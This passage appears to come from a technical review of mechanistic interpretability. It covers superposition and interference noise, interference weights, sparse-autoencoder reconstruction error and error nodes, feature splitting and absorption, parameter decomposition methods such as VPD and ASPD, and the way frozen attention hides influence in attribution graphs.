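| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing is better once $p$ falls below 4/7, and at $p = 0.01$ it is about 100 times better. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, sharing is better only below $p = 0.16$, because it degrades an important feature to represent a minor one. Trained toy models follow the same pattern. When features are dense, the models represent only the most important ones, and as features become sparser, they represent more.

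The ReLU is essential to this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a linear reader with a ReLU reader for two features in one dimension. The linear reader leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained however sparse the features are, but with the ReLU reader the unexplained share shrinks to zero as sparsity increases.

### The noise on one reading

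In a space with as many dimensions as a residual stream, even random directions barely overlap. The dot product of two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions averages zero and is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or 0.03 for $d = 1{,}000$. Among 100,000 such vectors, 100 times the number of dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is only about 0.2.

A single reading picks up the overlap with every active feature, though. If $k$ other features are active at strength 1, the reading of feature $i$ is

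$$\phi_i^\top x = x_i + \sum_{j\ \mathrm{active}} \phi_i^\top \phi_j$$

The sum has $k$ independent terms of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$. Positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the typical size of the sum is $\sqrt{k/d}$, or about 0.32 for $k = 100$ and $d = 1{,}000$. The readout is then $1 \pm 0.32$ for an active feature and $0 \pm 0.32$ for an inactive one.

A threshold removes most of the noise on inactive features. With a threshold of 0.5 and 100,000 stored features, the normal distribution gives the following:

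| Active features | Typical noise | Inactive features that pass | Active features missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | almost none | almost none |
| 30 | 0.17 | about 200 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.32 | about 5,700 | 5.7% |

The readings are clean with ten active features, but with a hundred, false alarms outnumber active features by more than fifty to one. Raising the threshold to 1 would cut the false alarms to about 80 but would miss half of the active features. A threshold also doesn't remove noise from the readings that pass it, so a reading of 1.3 stays at 1.3 even when the true value is 1.

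MLP neurons have a threshold, but the OV part of an attention head only multiplies by matrices, so it copies the noise to the new position along with the signal. It is also unclear which row of the table a real model resembles. The cross-layer transcoders in the previous section averaged 88 and 235 active features per token across all layers, but those figures depend heavily on the sparsity penalty.

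The square root in $\sqrt{k/d}$ depends on the overlaps having random signs. If the 100 active features overlapped with a reader by +0.01 on average, they would together contribute 1.0, as much as the feature itself. An overlap of 0.01 is only a third of the size that chance produces, so no single pair would look unusual. Interference could therefore become a diffuse influence that a search testing one feature at a time would be unlikely to find.

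In the worst case, every overlap has full size and the same sign, so the noise is $k/\sqrt{d}$ instead of $\sqrt{k/d}$. To keep it at or below 0.5, $d$ must be at least $4k^2$, or 40,000 dimensions for 100 active features. This rough calculation agrees with a theorem, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, that a linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features to recover every combination of them. A method that searches for the smallest set of features that could have produced the vector needs a width only about proportional to the number of active features. A neuron cannot run such a search because it applies only one linear map and one simple function. A researcher with a good decoder may therefore find information in the stream that no component of the model can use.

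### Where trained directions differ from random ones

Training cannot make the typical overlap much smaller. A mathematical result called the Welch bound puts the root-mean-square overlap of $n$ unit vectors at no less than

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}}$$

which for $n = 100{,}000$ and $d = 1{,}000$ is 0.0315, compared with 0.0316 for random vectors. But training can change which pairs of features overlap, and in which direction.

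Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) give several examples in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, which they describe as a very preliminary note. In one toy model, the features form regular pentagons, five to a plane. Each feature overlaps by +0.31 with its two neighbours and by −0.81 with the other two features in its pentagon. ReLU removes the negative overlaps, however large they are, and a bias of −0.31 removes the positive ones but also lowers the feature's own reading. In another model, where each feature is active one time in a thousand, the features form no regular shape, but the interference terms have a ceiling.

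Features in real text also occur together in patterns, so Olah and colleagues built a model with two sets of 100 features that are never active at the same time. The weights between the two sets varied more than those within a set and included very large negative values. Overlap between features from different sets does no harm on the training data, where they are never active together. It could do harm on an unusual input that activates both sets at once, and the random-direction calculation would underestimate the noise in that case.

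### Interference weights

Overlap between features also creates connections between them. Because all the features share one space, the virtual weight from an earlier feature to a later one is almost always nonzero, even when the connection is useless to the model. Olah and colleagues call these useless weights interference weights.

The toy network of Elhage and colleagues also has interference weights. It is trained to reproduce each input feature, so the matrix $W^\top W$ that connects inputs to outputs should ideally have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Any nonzero weight off the diagonal is interference. Olah and colleagues trained two copies of the network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starting points. The useful weights were large and positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

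Nobody knows the ideal matrix for a real model, but one can test a weight by removing it. The weight is useful if the loss rises and interference otherwise. Size is a poor substitute for this test. Olah and colleagues also trained a toy network on a more complicated task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, and its useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. Testing the weights one by one takes too much computation in a large model, because ten million features have on the order of $10^{14}$ possible connections.

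Attribution graphs avoid much of the problem, and Olah and colleagues say that this was an important reason for designing them. A graph includes only features that are active on its prompt, so it leaves out large weights between features that never occur together. Interference between features that are active on the same prompt has a real effect, so an unpruned graph correctly includes it. Pruning then discards most of this interference because it is spread over many weak edges.

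Olah and colleagues think interference weights probably matter less for alignment than useful weights, because they do not help the model and training would remove them if there were room. They are not fully convinced, however, and mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. If that is right, leaving interference out of an explanation would be riskiest for the inputs an attacker would choose.

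### Computing with shared neurons

Networks can also compute in superposition. In 2024, Hänni and colleagues studied networks that take many on-off features, only a few of which are on at once, and compute whether both features in each pair are on. With one neuron per pair, 10,000 features would need about 50 million neurons, but Hänni and colleagues found a construction that needs far fewer.

In a simplified version with 10,000 neurons, each neuron reads a random 5% of the features, adds up their values, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so its output is zero unless at least two of its features are on. About 25 neurons (10,000 × 0.05²) read both features in any pair, and their average output is the reading for that pair. If three features are on, each of the 25 neurons for a pair with both members on outputs at least 1, and the average is about 1.05. For a pair with only one member on, a neuron's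 output is above zero only if it also reads another feature that is on, and the average is about 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 in the next layer separates the two cases.

Each neuron here helps detect more than 100,000 pairs, and removing one lowers the reading of any pair it helps detect by only about 4%. A circuit with features as nodes would show the detection of a pair as one contribution, while a circuit with neurons as nodes would show it as 25 weak contributions, any of which a pruning rule might drop.

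This kind of sharing has limits. Shi and colleagues cite Adler and Shavit's result that, for certain families of sparse logical tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute any task in the family must be wider than a layer that only stores the answers. Such results concern what networks can do in principle, and a trained network may not use its neurons this way.

When features share a dimension, it can also be unclear what a weight is for. In an example from Olah and colleagues, a network has to double two features that it stores in one dimension with opposite signs. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If each feature's circuit added its own weight of 2, the total would be 4. One therefore cannot always divide a network's weights among its circuits by subtraction.

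### Whether the small terms add up

The most direct measurements come from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026). They trained a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional stream and 2.9 million parameters, small enough to examine nearly every connection. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features plus an error term, then computed all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output logits. There were about 331 million, roughly a hundred times the model's parameter count.

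In one example, the model has read the word ACETYLCHOLINE as far as "IN" and correctly predicts "E". The residual stream carries three contributions to this prediction, and "E" is not the top token in any of them. The top token is " Mrs" for the direct path from the current token, "ely" for the attention path and "ATION" for the MLP path. Only "E" scores fairly high in all three, so it has the highest total. The largest weight on the direct path from "IN" to any output token is for "utions", and this weight is pure interference because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text.

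It does little damage, because the softmax that turns logits into probabilities filters it out. Turner and colleagues measure a weight's effectiveness as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

where $a$ lists the changes that the weight makes to the logits and the variance uses the model's own output probabilities $p$. Raising one token's logit by 1 gives about 0.1 if that token has a probability of 30%, and 0.0000005 if it has a probability of one in a million. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token, because "utions" is almost never a plausible continuation there.

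Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the model in order, starting with the least effective, and measured its loss on text that it had not seen:

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing 70% of the weights deleted some 230 million connections at once, and the probability of the correct next token fell by only about 1% in relative terms. Single-feature ablations cannot replace this test of the whole tail's combined effect, which was very small here. Removing the next 15% of the weights reduced the probability by more than five times as much as removing the first 70%. There is no sharp line between connections that matter and those that don't, and a graph that keeps only the strongest few percent would discard many that matter.

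However, the measure is an average over ordinary text, so a set of weights could barely affect it and still matter a great deal on a few rare prompts. The loss can also stay the same while the predictions change, if some get better and others get worse. A one-layer model also cannot show whether interference grows or fades as later layers process the outputs of earlier ones.

Harmful weights were common but weak. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% lowered the loss on average, 12.7% never had any effect, and the remaining 40% or so were harmful or neutral on average. Within each type of connection, the strongest helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. This is roughly what one would expect, since training corrects a harmful weight only in proportion to the damage it does.

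Turner and colleagues also hoped that removing the interference would leave a small, readable network, but it did not. They estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take about 8 million virtual weights (2.4% of them), and that keeping 99% would take about 45 million (13.6%). Both counts exceed the number of parameters in the original model. They think the remedy is to choose better features rather than to find a better way of ranking weights.

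Reading the weights on only one path can mislead even without interference. One feature in the model is active on new lines in code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. The feature also receives information about position through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving an almost constant amount. Negative weights from other kinds of white space help the feature pick out new lines by preventing it from becoming active there.

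### Cammarata's case that neurons are already clean

Much of the early evidence for superposition came from neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who had found that evidence, withdrew his interpretation of it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, he argues as a working hypothesis that researchers misread their best examples and that most neurons are understandable as they are.

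The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now believes it detects a V shape they share. The last layer of that network looked almost entirely uninterpretable, which he attributes to its architecture. With later architectural improvements and the same size and training data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, he found neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, but none that combined unrelated things.

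For language models, Cammarata offers a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. It counts each neuron's positive and negative sides as separate poles. About 90% of the poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and he does not yet understand 2–4%. He explains most of the apparent mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gains related functions during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

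The size of the improvement is hard to judge. Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times. On the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz warns against treating the increase from 1.7% to 90% as progress on a single scale. The models and the standards for calling a neuron interpretable both differ.

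Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that standard for a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (IBTimes UK) reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The cat and car neuron can be counted as having one meaning or two, depending on how it is described. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (HeadTopics) reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

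Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. Interference should show up in the weak activations, because overlap between features mostly produces small readings and only rarely large ones. In his experience, neurons respond weakly to things related to their main subject. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If this holds in general, it counts against the idea that features are packed arbitrarily into neurons. Testing it would require a systematic sample of weak activations, rated by people who do not know which neuron each one came from. His technical companion paper has not yet appeared.

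### What clean neurons would mean for the stream

The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that features at right angles to one another do not interfere, but still produce polysemantic neurons if their directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. Polysemantic neurons therefore do not prove that a model uses superposition.

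Superposition can occur in the residual stream even if every neuron has exactly one meaning. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, all writing to a stream of 1,600 dimensions, so at most 1,600 of them could write in mutually orthogonal directions. Some of the overlap would be harmless, since two neurons for kinds of car may well write nearly the same thing. But if the neurons have anything like 300,000 distinct meanings, most of the overlap must be between neurons with unrelated meanings.

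In the tiny model of Turner and colleagues, for example, the weight from "IN" to "utions" connects an input token to an output token, so each end has a single known meaning and no dictionary is involved. Interference still arises because the connection runs through a stream with 256 dimensions for a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. An entirely clean set of neurons would also have interference for this reason.

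Cammarata's claim would still help circuit tracing if it holds up. A graph with neurons as nodes would need no trained dictionary and would have no reconstruction error in its MLP blocks. Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that transcoders follow an MLP best where they copy its neurons also favours this approach. However, a graph can be incomplete even if its nodes are readable. The Hindustan Times reports that Nanda worries about how neurons act in combination. The article's example is a neuron for pointed objects that might form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks, which explaining each neuron separately would not reveal. A graph of neurons may also have far more active nodes than a graph of dictionary features, each with a smaller effect, so pruning would discard more.

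### Training models with few connections

Another way to limit interference is to train models with few connections. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported training transformers in which the great majority of weights are exactly zero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which prevents most of the accidental connections found in ordinary models. To find the circuit for a task, they trained a mask that removes as much of the network as possible while the model can still do the task.

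Turner and colleagues summarise the results as showing that sparser weights make a model easier to interpret but less capable, and that larger models offer a better trade-off between the two. A loss of capability is expected if superposition is useful. In the toy model, a network whose features cannot share dimensions has to drop some of them, and the sparser the features are, the more it loses compared with a network that uses superposition. The circuits found in the specially trained model also do not by themselves explain how an ordinary model does the same task.

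A small circuit found this way can misrepresent even the sparse model. Turner and colleagues report that Drori repeated the experiment and found small, interpretable circuits that were sometimes unfaithful to what the model computes. The search favours circuits that do the task with few parts, and those parts may do it differently from the whole model. Drori therefore advises against optimising only for small circuits with a low loss.

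## What feature dictionaries fail to reconstruct

A circuit made of heads or neurons consists of the model's own parts, so nothing is left over inside its nodes. A circuit made of features always has a remainder, because the features come from a trained dictionary that only approximates the model's activations. For an activation vector $a$, the dictionary gives

$$a = \sum_i x_i\, d_i + \varepsilon$$

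where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $x_i$ is how active that feature is (zero for nearly all features on any one token), and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The cross-layer transcoders behind attribution graphs split MLP outputs in this way. Most research on the error has used a simpler kind of dictionary, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which reconstructs an activation from that same activation instead of predicting a block's output from its input. With both kinds, the error enters the graph as an error node. Graphs built on SAEs can include edges from earlier features into such a node, which attribution graphs do not, but in neither case does the node have an interpretation.

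### Small errors with large effects

Researchers usually report the error as a share of the variance in $a$. That share reflects the length of the error vector. Later layers read the stream only along certain directions, though, so the effect of an error also depends on where it points. Let $m$ be a score computed from the output, such as the difference between two logits, and let $\nabla m$ be its gradient with respect to $a$. Removing the error changes the score by about

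$$\Delta m \approx -\nabla m \cdot \varepsilon$$

Suppose $a$ has 1,000 entries and a length of 10, and the dictionary accounts for 96% of its squared length. The error then has a length of 2. If the error points in a random direction, its component along the gradient is typically only about 0.06. An error pointing straight along the gradient has a component of 2, so its effect is about 30 times larger for the same loss of variance.

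*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes how Wes Gurnee found earlier that year that replacing a model's activations with SAE reconstructions increased its loss more than random perturbations of the same length as the reconstruction error did. In follow-up work, Heimersheim and Mendel, and then Lee and Heimersheim, replaced the random perturbation with a step in the direction of the difference between two real activations. Compared with that baseline, the SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful.

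A likely reason is that real activations differ from one another in directions the model uses, while most of a random vector lies in directions it hardly uses. If so, Gurnee's result is weaker evidence of a defect specific to SAEs. The error is still a problem for circuits, because leaving it out disturbs the model about as much as moving the activation the same distance towards one from unrelated text.

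### Linear and nonlinear error

Gao and others observed that the error falls with dictionary size along a curve that levels off above zero, so making dictionaries larger may not eliminate it. To find out what this persistent part of the error consists of, Engels and colleagues looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the activation.

If a dictionary lacks a feature with direction $d$, its error contains $(d^\top a)\,d$, which is a linear function of $a$. A threshold produces an error that is not linear in the feature's true value. For example, a feature with a threshold of 0.5 returns 0.6 when the true value is 0.6, but returns 0 when the true value is 0.4, so the error is 0 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

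Engels and colleagues ran the regression for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, and less for larger dictionaries. They then measured how much of the original activation remained unexplained after adding this prediction to the reconstruction $\hat a$:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(a,\ \hat a + Ba\big)$$

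In the middle layers, the nonlinear part of the reconstruction error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude, as long as the number of active features per token was fixed. Larger dictionaries improved there only by reducing the linear part, as one would expect if that part contains features the smaller dictionaries had not learned. In some other layers, the nonlinear part shrank a little. Larger dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

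Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. The nonlinear part still affects the model's performance. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, restoring either part recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size.

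A better method of choosing feature activations for a fixed dictionary reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Engels and colleagues argue that the nonlinear part probably doesn't consist of features the dictionary has yet to learn. If it consists of nonlinear functions of features instead, SAEs of any size may be unable to learn it.

Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the error at one layer from SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into it. These predictions explained up to about 10% of the error. An attribution graph could use them to give its error nodes some incoming edges, but around 90% of each error would remain unexplained.

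### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measured what the errors contribute to a particular behaviour. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model. The errors made up 1–15% of the variance. They treated every feature and every error vector as a node and estimated its effect on the model's choice between a singular and a plural verb. To do this, they patched between sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. They included in the circuit the nodes whose effect was above a threshold.

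Marks and colleagues tested a circuit by setting every node outside it to that node's average value. They then measured the circuit's faithfulness on a scale where 1 matches the full model's score and 0 matches the score with every node averaged. They applied the test from layer 2 onwards because earlier layers mostly respond to specific words, which differ between the sentences used to find the circuit and those used to test it. Across four types of sentence, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance. With neurons as nodes, it took about 1,500 to account for half.

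The comparison favors the feature circuits because an error node counts as one node even though it holds a vector of 512 numbers. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did moderate damage. Removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful a circuit could become, no matter how many features it included.

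The residual stream is more sensitive to missing reconstruction error because it carries the sum of everything written so far. Leaving out an MLP's error removes only part of one block's contribution, and everything earlier blocks wrote is still there. If the stream's own error is left out at every layer, all information has to pass through a dictionary each time, and later layers lose whatever the features at one layer cannot express.

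The error nodes in these circuits carry some information about grammatical number. They had to pass the same selection as features. Since the paired sentences differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, an error node can affect the verb only if its value depends on that difference. A drop in performance would not prove this by itself, because the features alone might put the model in a state that no text would produce, so that later layers stop working properly.

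In 2025, researchers repeated the task on Gemma-2-2B and traced this information further. When they removed nearly all of the stream's reconstruction errors at the last word, faithfulness fell to 0.13. When they then restored a few dozen dictionary features in two middle layers to their original values, it rose to roughly 0.8. Much of the errors' effect therefore seems to pass through dictionary features a few layers later. Tracing those features back through a graph would lead to error nodes that nobody can interpret.

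The faithfulness of 0.21 sometimes quoted from Marks and colleagues belongs to one 86-node circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", after which the model has to choose "does" over "do". They set a high threshold so that they could label every node by hand. Lower thresholds give larger and more faithful circuits, so 0.21 isn't an upper limit for feature circuits. One of the circuit's two pathways detects the subject's number and promotes matching verbs in general. The other uses features for clause boundaries to carry the number past "managers". These pathways are plausible, but the circuit leaves out most of what the model needs for the task, even with its error nodes included.

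Another experiment in the same paper is more encouraging. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On balanced test data, its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession only 62% of the time. The researchers labelled the 67 features in the classifier's circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to profession and removed them. Its answers then matched gender 54% of the time, where chance is 50%, and profession 88.5% of the time.

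After further training on the original biased data, the match between the classifier's predictions and gender fell to 52%. If the errors had contained much usable information about gender, the classifier could have kept using it during this training. The dictionary had therefore captured nearly everything the classifier relied on, at least for this concept.

### A refusal without a traceable cause

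The share of a computation left in error nodes depends heavily on the input. Ameisen and colleagues give an extreme example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a prompt with scrambled letters and misplaced capitals, a user asks for an office macro that finds and steals passwords, and the model refuses. The graph shows refusal features at the end of the prompt, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so researchers cannot trace the refusal back to what triggered it.

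Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the prompt is unlike the text on which they trained the dictionary. Average reconstruction figures are therefore a poor guide for this use, since attackers pick unusual inputs on purpose. The model evidently recognised this prompt well enough to refuse, so its activations contained information that the dictionary couldn't express.

### What the error may contain

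Rare features are the simplest candidates for what a dictionary fails to reconstruct. Suppose one feature has a strength of 5 but is active on one token in a million, while another has a strength of 0.5 and is active on one in a hundred. Leaving out the rare feature adds 0.000025 to the average squared error, while leaving out the common one adds 0.0025, a hundred times as much. A dictionary with limited space will therefore learn the common one. On the few prompts where the rare feature is active, however, the error contains a signal ten times as strong as the common feature. Engels and colleagues cite evidence from Anthropic that the frequency of a concept, such as a city or a chemical element, predicts whether an SAE learns it.

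A feature that is almost always active causes the opposite problem. It adds about as much to the average number of active features per token as a hundred features that are each active on one token in a hundred, so the sparsity penalty discourages it however useful it is. Gao and colleagues suspected that the persistent error has this kind of dense structure, and Engels and colleagues suggested adding a small channel to SAEs that is exempt from the penalty.

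Some variables may also not be represented as single directions. Earlier, Engels and others found that Mistral and Llama models represent the values of some variables as positions on a circle in two dimensions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) studies curved representations, including one that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to track the number of characters already in a line of text.

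A dictionary can approximate a circle by placing $n$ features at equal distances around it and activating the nearest one. If all positions are equally likely, the unexplained share of the variance is

$$\frac12 - \frac{\sin 2\theta}{4\theta}, \qquad \theta = \frac{\pi}{n}$$

| Features around the circle | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| 6 | 8.7% |
| 12 | 2.3% |
| 24 | 0.6% |

Two active features at a time could represent every position exactly, but this would double the sparsity penalty, so the dictionary is likely to use many features instead. The remaining error is then small, but it understates what is lost. The graph splits the model's single variable, its position on the circle, into 24 separate nodes. If a later layer rotates the circle by a fixed angle, the graph shows that one operation as two dozen unrelated edges.

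### Splitting and absorption

Dictionaries also split concepts that do have a single direction into several features. This feature splitting explains why Ameisen and colleagues found no feature common to all twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during". Suppose the model writes $d + 0.2\,e_1$ before "during" in historical text and $d + 0.2\,e_2$ in recipes, where $d$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are unit vectors at right angles. A single feature for $d$ leaves a squared error of 0.04 in both cases, while two features, one for each context, leave no error. Only one of the two is active at a time, so the sparsity penalty does not discourage the split, and a large enough dictionary will learn both features.

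Absorption leaves gaps in a general feature. Ameisen and colleagues describe a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". If a dictionary has separate features for "US city" and "New York", both are active on a text about New York, and the sparsity penalty is about $2\lambda$. If the New York feature's output also includes the "US city" direction, the general feature can stay inactive, which gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of only $\lambda$.

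Error nodes don't reveal absorption, because the error can be zero even when it occurs. The "US city" feature will be missing from the graph of a prompt about New York. A researcher who ablates that feature will see no effect and may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept there. Splitting and absorption can also make explanations of different prompts hard to combine, since the same step in the model may involve different features each time.

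A smaller dictionary would keep features more general but leave more of the computation in the reconstruction errors. Ameisen and colleagues think dictionaries need features at several levels of generality. They point to "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The smaller dictionaries have to reconstruct the activation on their own, so general features remain useful.

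Low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the variables the model uses. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions hardly move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) compares dictionaries trained from different random starting points by matching each direction in one with the most similar direction in the other. For a small transformer trained on arithmetic, the reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20, when the dictionaries were no more similar to each other than random ones. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Stopping training when the error levelled off would therefore have produced features that depended mostly on chance.

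### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition divides up the model's weights instead of its activations, and it aims to avoid both the error term and feature splitting. Braun and colleagues proposed an early version in 2025, and a cheaper one called stochastic parameter decomposition followed the same year. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, present a successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

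$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each part reads the activation along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. The method can use more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets it separate mechanisms that share dimensions. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact. Unlike an error node, $\Delta$ is the same for every input, so it can't supply a separate correction for each prompt. Training also penalises its size.

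There are countless ways to write a matrix as a sum, most of them useless. VPD therefore also trains a function that gives each part an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 on each input. The network then has to give nearly the same output with the weights

$$W(m) = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top \quad\text{for any}\quad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A part with an importance of 1 must be kept, while one with an importance of 0 can be kept, partly removed or fully removed. Another term in the training loss keeps the number of important parts on each input small.

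The words "for any" should prevent splitting. Suppose the original matrix performs an operation with strength 1, and a decomposition contains two copies of that operation, one for historical text and one for recipes. If each copy has strength ½, so that they add up to the original, removing the recipe copy on a historical text halves the output. If each has strength 1, leaving the recipe copy in place doubles it. Either way, some permitted choice of $m$ changes the output, so the two copies have to merge. This test does not apply to a transcoder, because its inactive features are off.

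There are too many combinations of parts to try them all, so the 2025 method tried random ones, while VPD searches for the combination that does the most damage. The difference is large when there are many small effects. Suppose training has marked 1,000 parts as unimportant on some input, and removing any one of them shifts a logit by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Removing a random fraction of each part typically shifts the logit by about 0.09. An adversarial search removes only the 500 parts whose removal shifts the logit in the same direction, which moves it by 5. VPD thus tests directly for diffuse influence that pruning an attribution graph can discard.

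Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They report a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders achieved, with comparable interpretability and less feature splitting. Many parts of the attention weights spanned several heads. They also drew attribution graphs with these parts as nodes, showing, for example, how the model closes brackets and chooses between "his" and "her". Finally, they edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. Such edits are a demanding test because the parts must do in the real model what their descriptions imply.

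The model is tiny by current standards, and the method has so far not transferred well to larger ones. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tested VPD on one weight matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. In one test, a language model had to pick the odd one out of five examples, four on which a part was active and one from a different part. For Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 20% of the time with VPD's parts, no better than guessing, and 62% of the time with parts from the paper's own method, ASPD. Cao and colleagues think VPD does worse in deep models because it learns partly from changes in the final output, many layers away from the matrix. Adding a loss at the matrix's own output improved VPD's results. A rival group ran these tests on single matrices, so the results don't settle how well VPD would do on a whole large model with training designed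 for it.

ASPD scales by giving up much of what distinguished parameter decomposition from dictionaries. Each part of the matrix is active only when a matching feature in the residual stream is active, and the active parts are trained to reproduce the matrix's output on that token. VPD requires that the parts sum to the weights and survive arbitrary ablations. Cao and colleagues left out these requirements because they had mixed or negative effects on ASPD. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of ASPD. Like a transcoder, ASPD doesn't reconstruct the output exactly, so a circuit built from its parts would need error nodes again.

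## Influence through attention patterns

An attribution graph doesn't show a feature's influence on where a head attends, because researchers fix every attention pattern before they compute the edges. The graph includes reconstruction errors as error nodes, but it would omit the influence on attention even if the dictionary reconstructed every activation perfectly.

### What freezing attention removes

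At position $i$, a head outputs $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$. Suppose a feature makes a small change $\delta_j$ to the stream at each position $j$. The head's output then changes by about

$$\Delta\mathrm{out}_i \approx W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, \delta_j \;+\; W_O \sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

The first sum is the change in what the head copies if its attention stays the same. The second comes from the change in attention, which makes the head copy more from some tokens and less from others. Freezing attention sets $\Delta A_{ij}$ to zero, which removes the second sum. The rest is linear, so doubling a feature doubles its effect and the effects of several features add up. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, finding a circuit then takes only one forward and one backward pass (*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, 2024).

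An ablation in the original model affects both sums, so a graph can show almost no influence for a word that the model's answer depends on. For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but "National" hardly affects the answer in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly contributes to attention patterns.

Freezing is still common practice, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) builds its graphs this way.

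### Two prompts the graph does not explain

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has edges from "Sally" features at the first mention to "say Sally" features and to the output. The graph traces the output to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model copied that word rather than "loved" or "sad", which also occurred earlier.

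The likely mechanism is induction, which researchers had already explained in small models. An early head at "Sally" attends to the token before it and adds the information that this token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", a later head attends to the token that followed an earlier "Aunt", which is "Sally", and copies it. The later head does this matching in its QK part, which the graph treats as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might be seen as a regression here, since earlier methods could explain induction.

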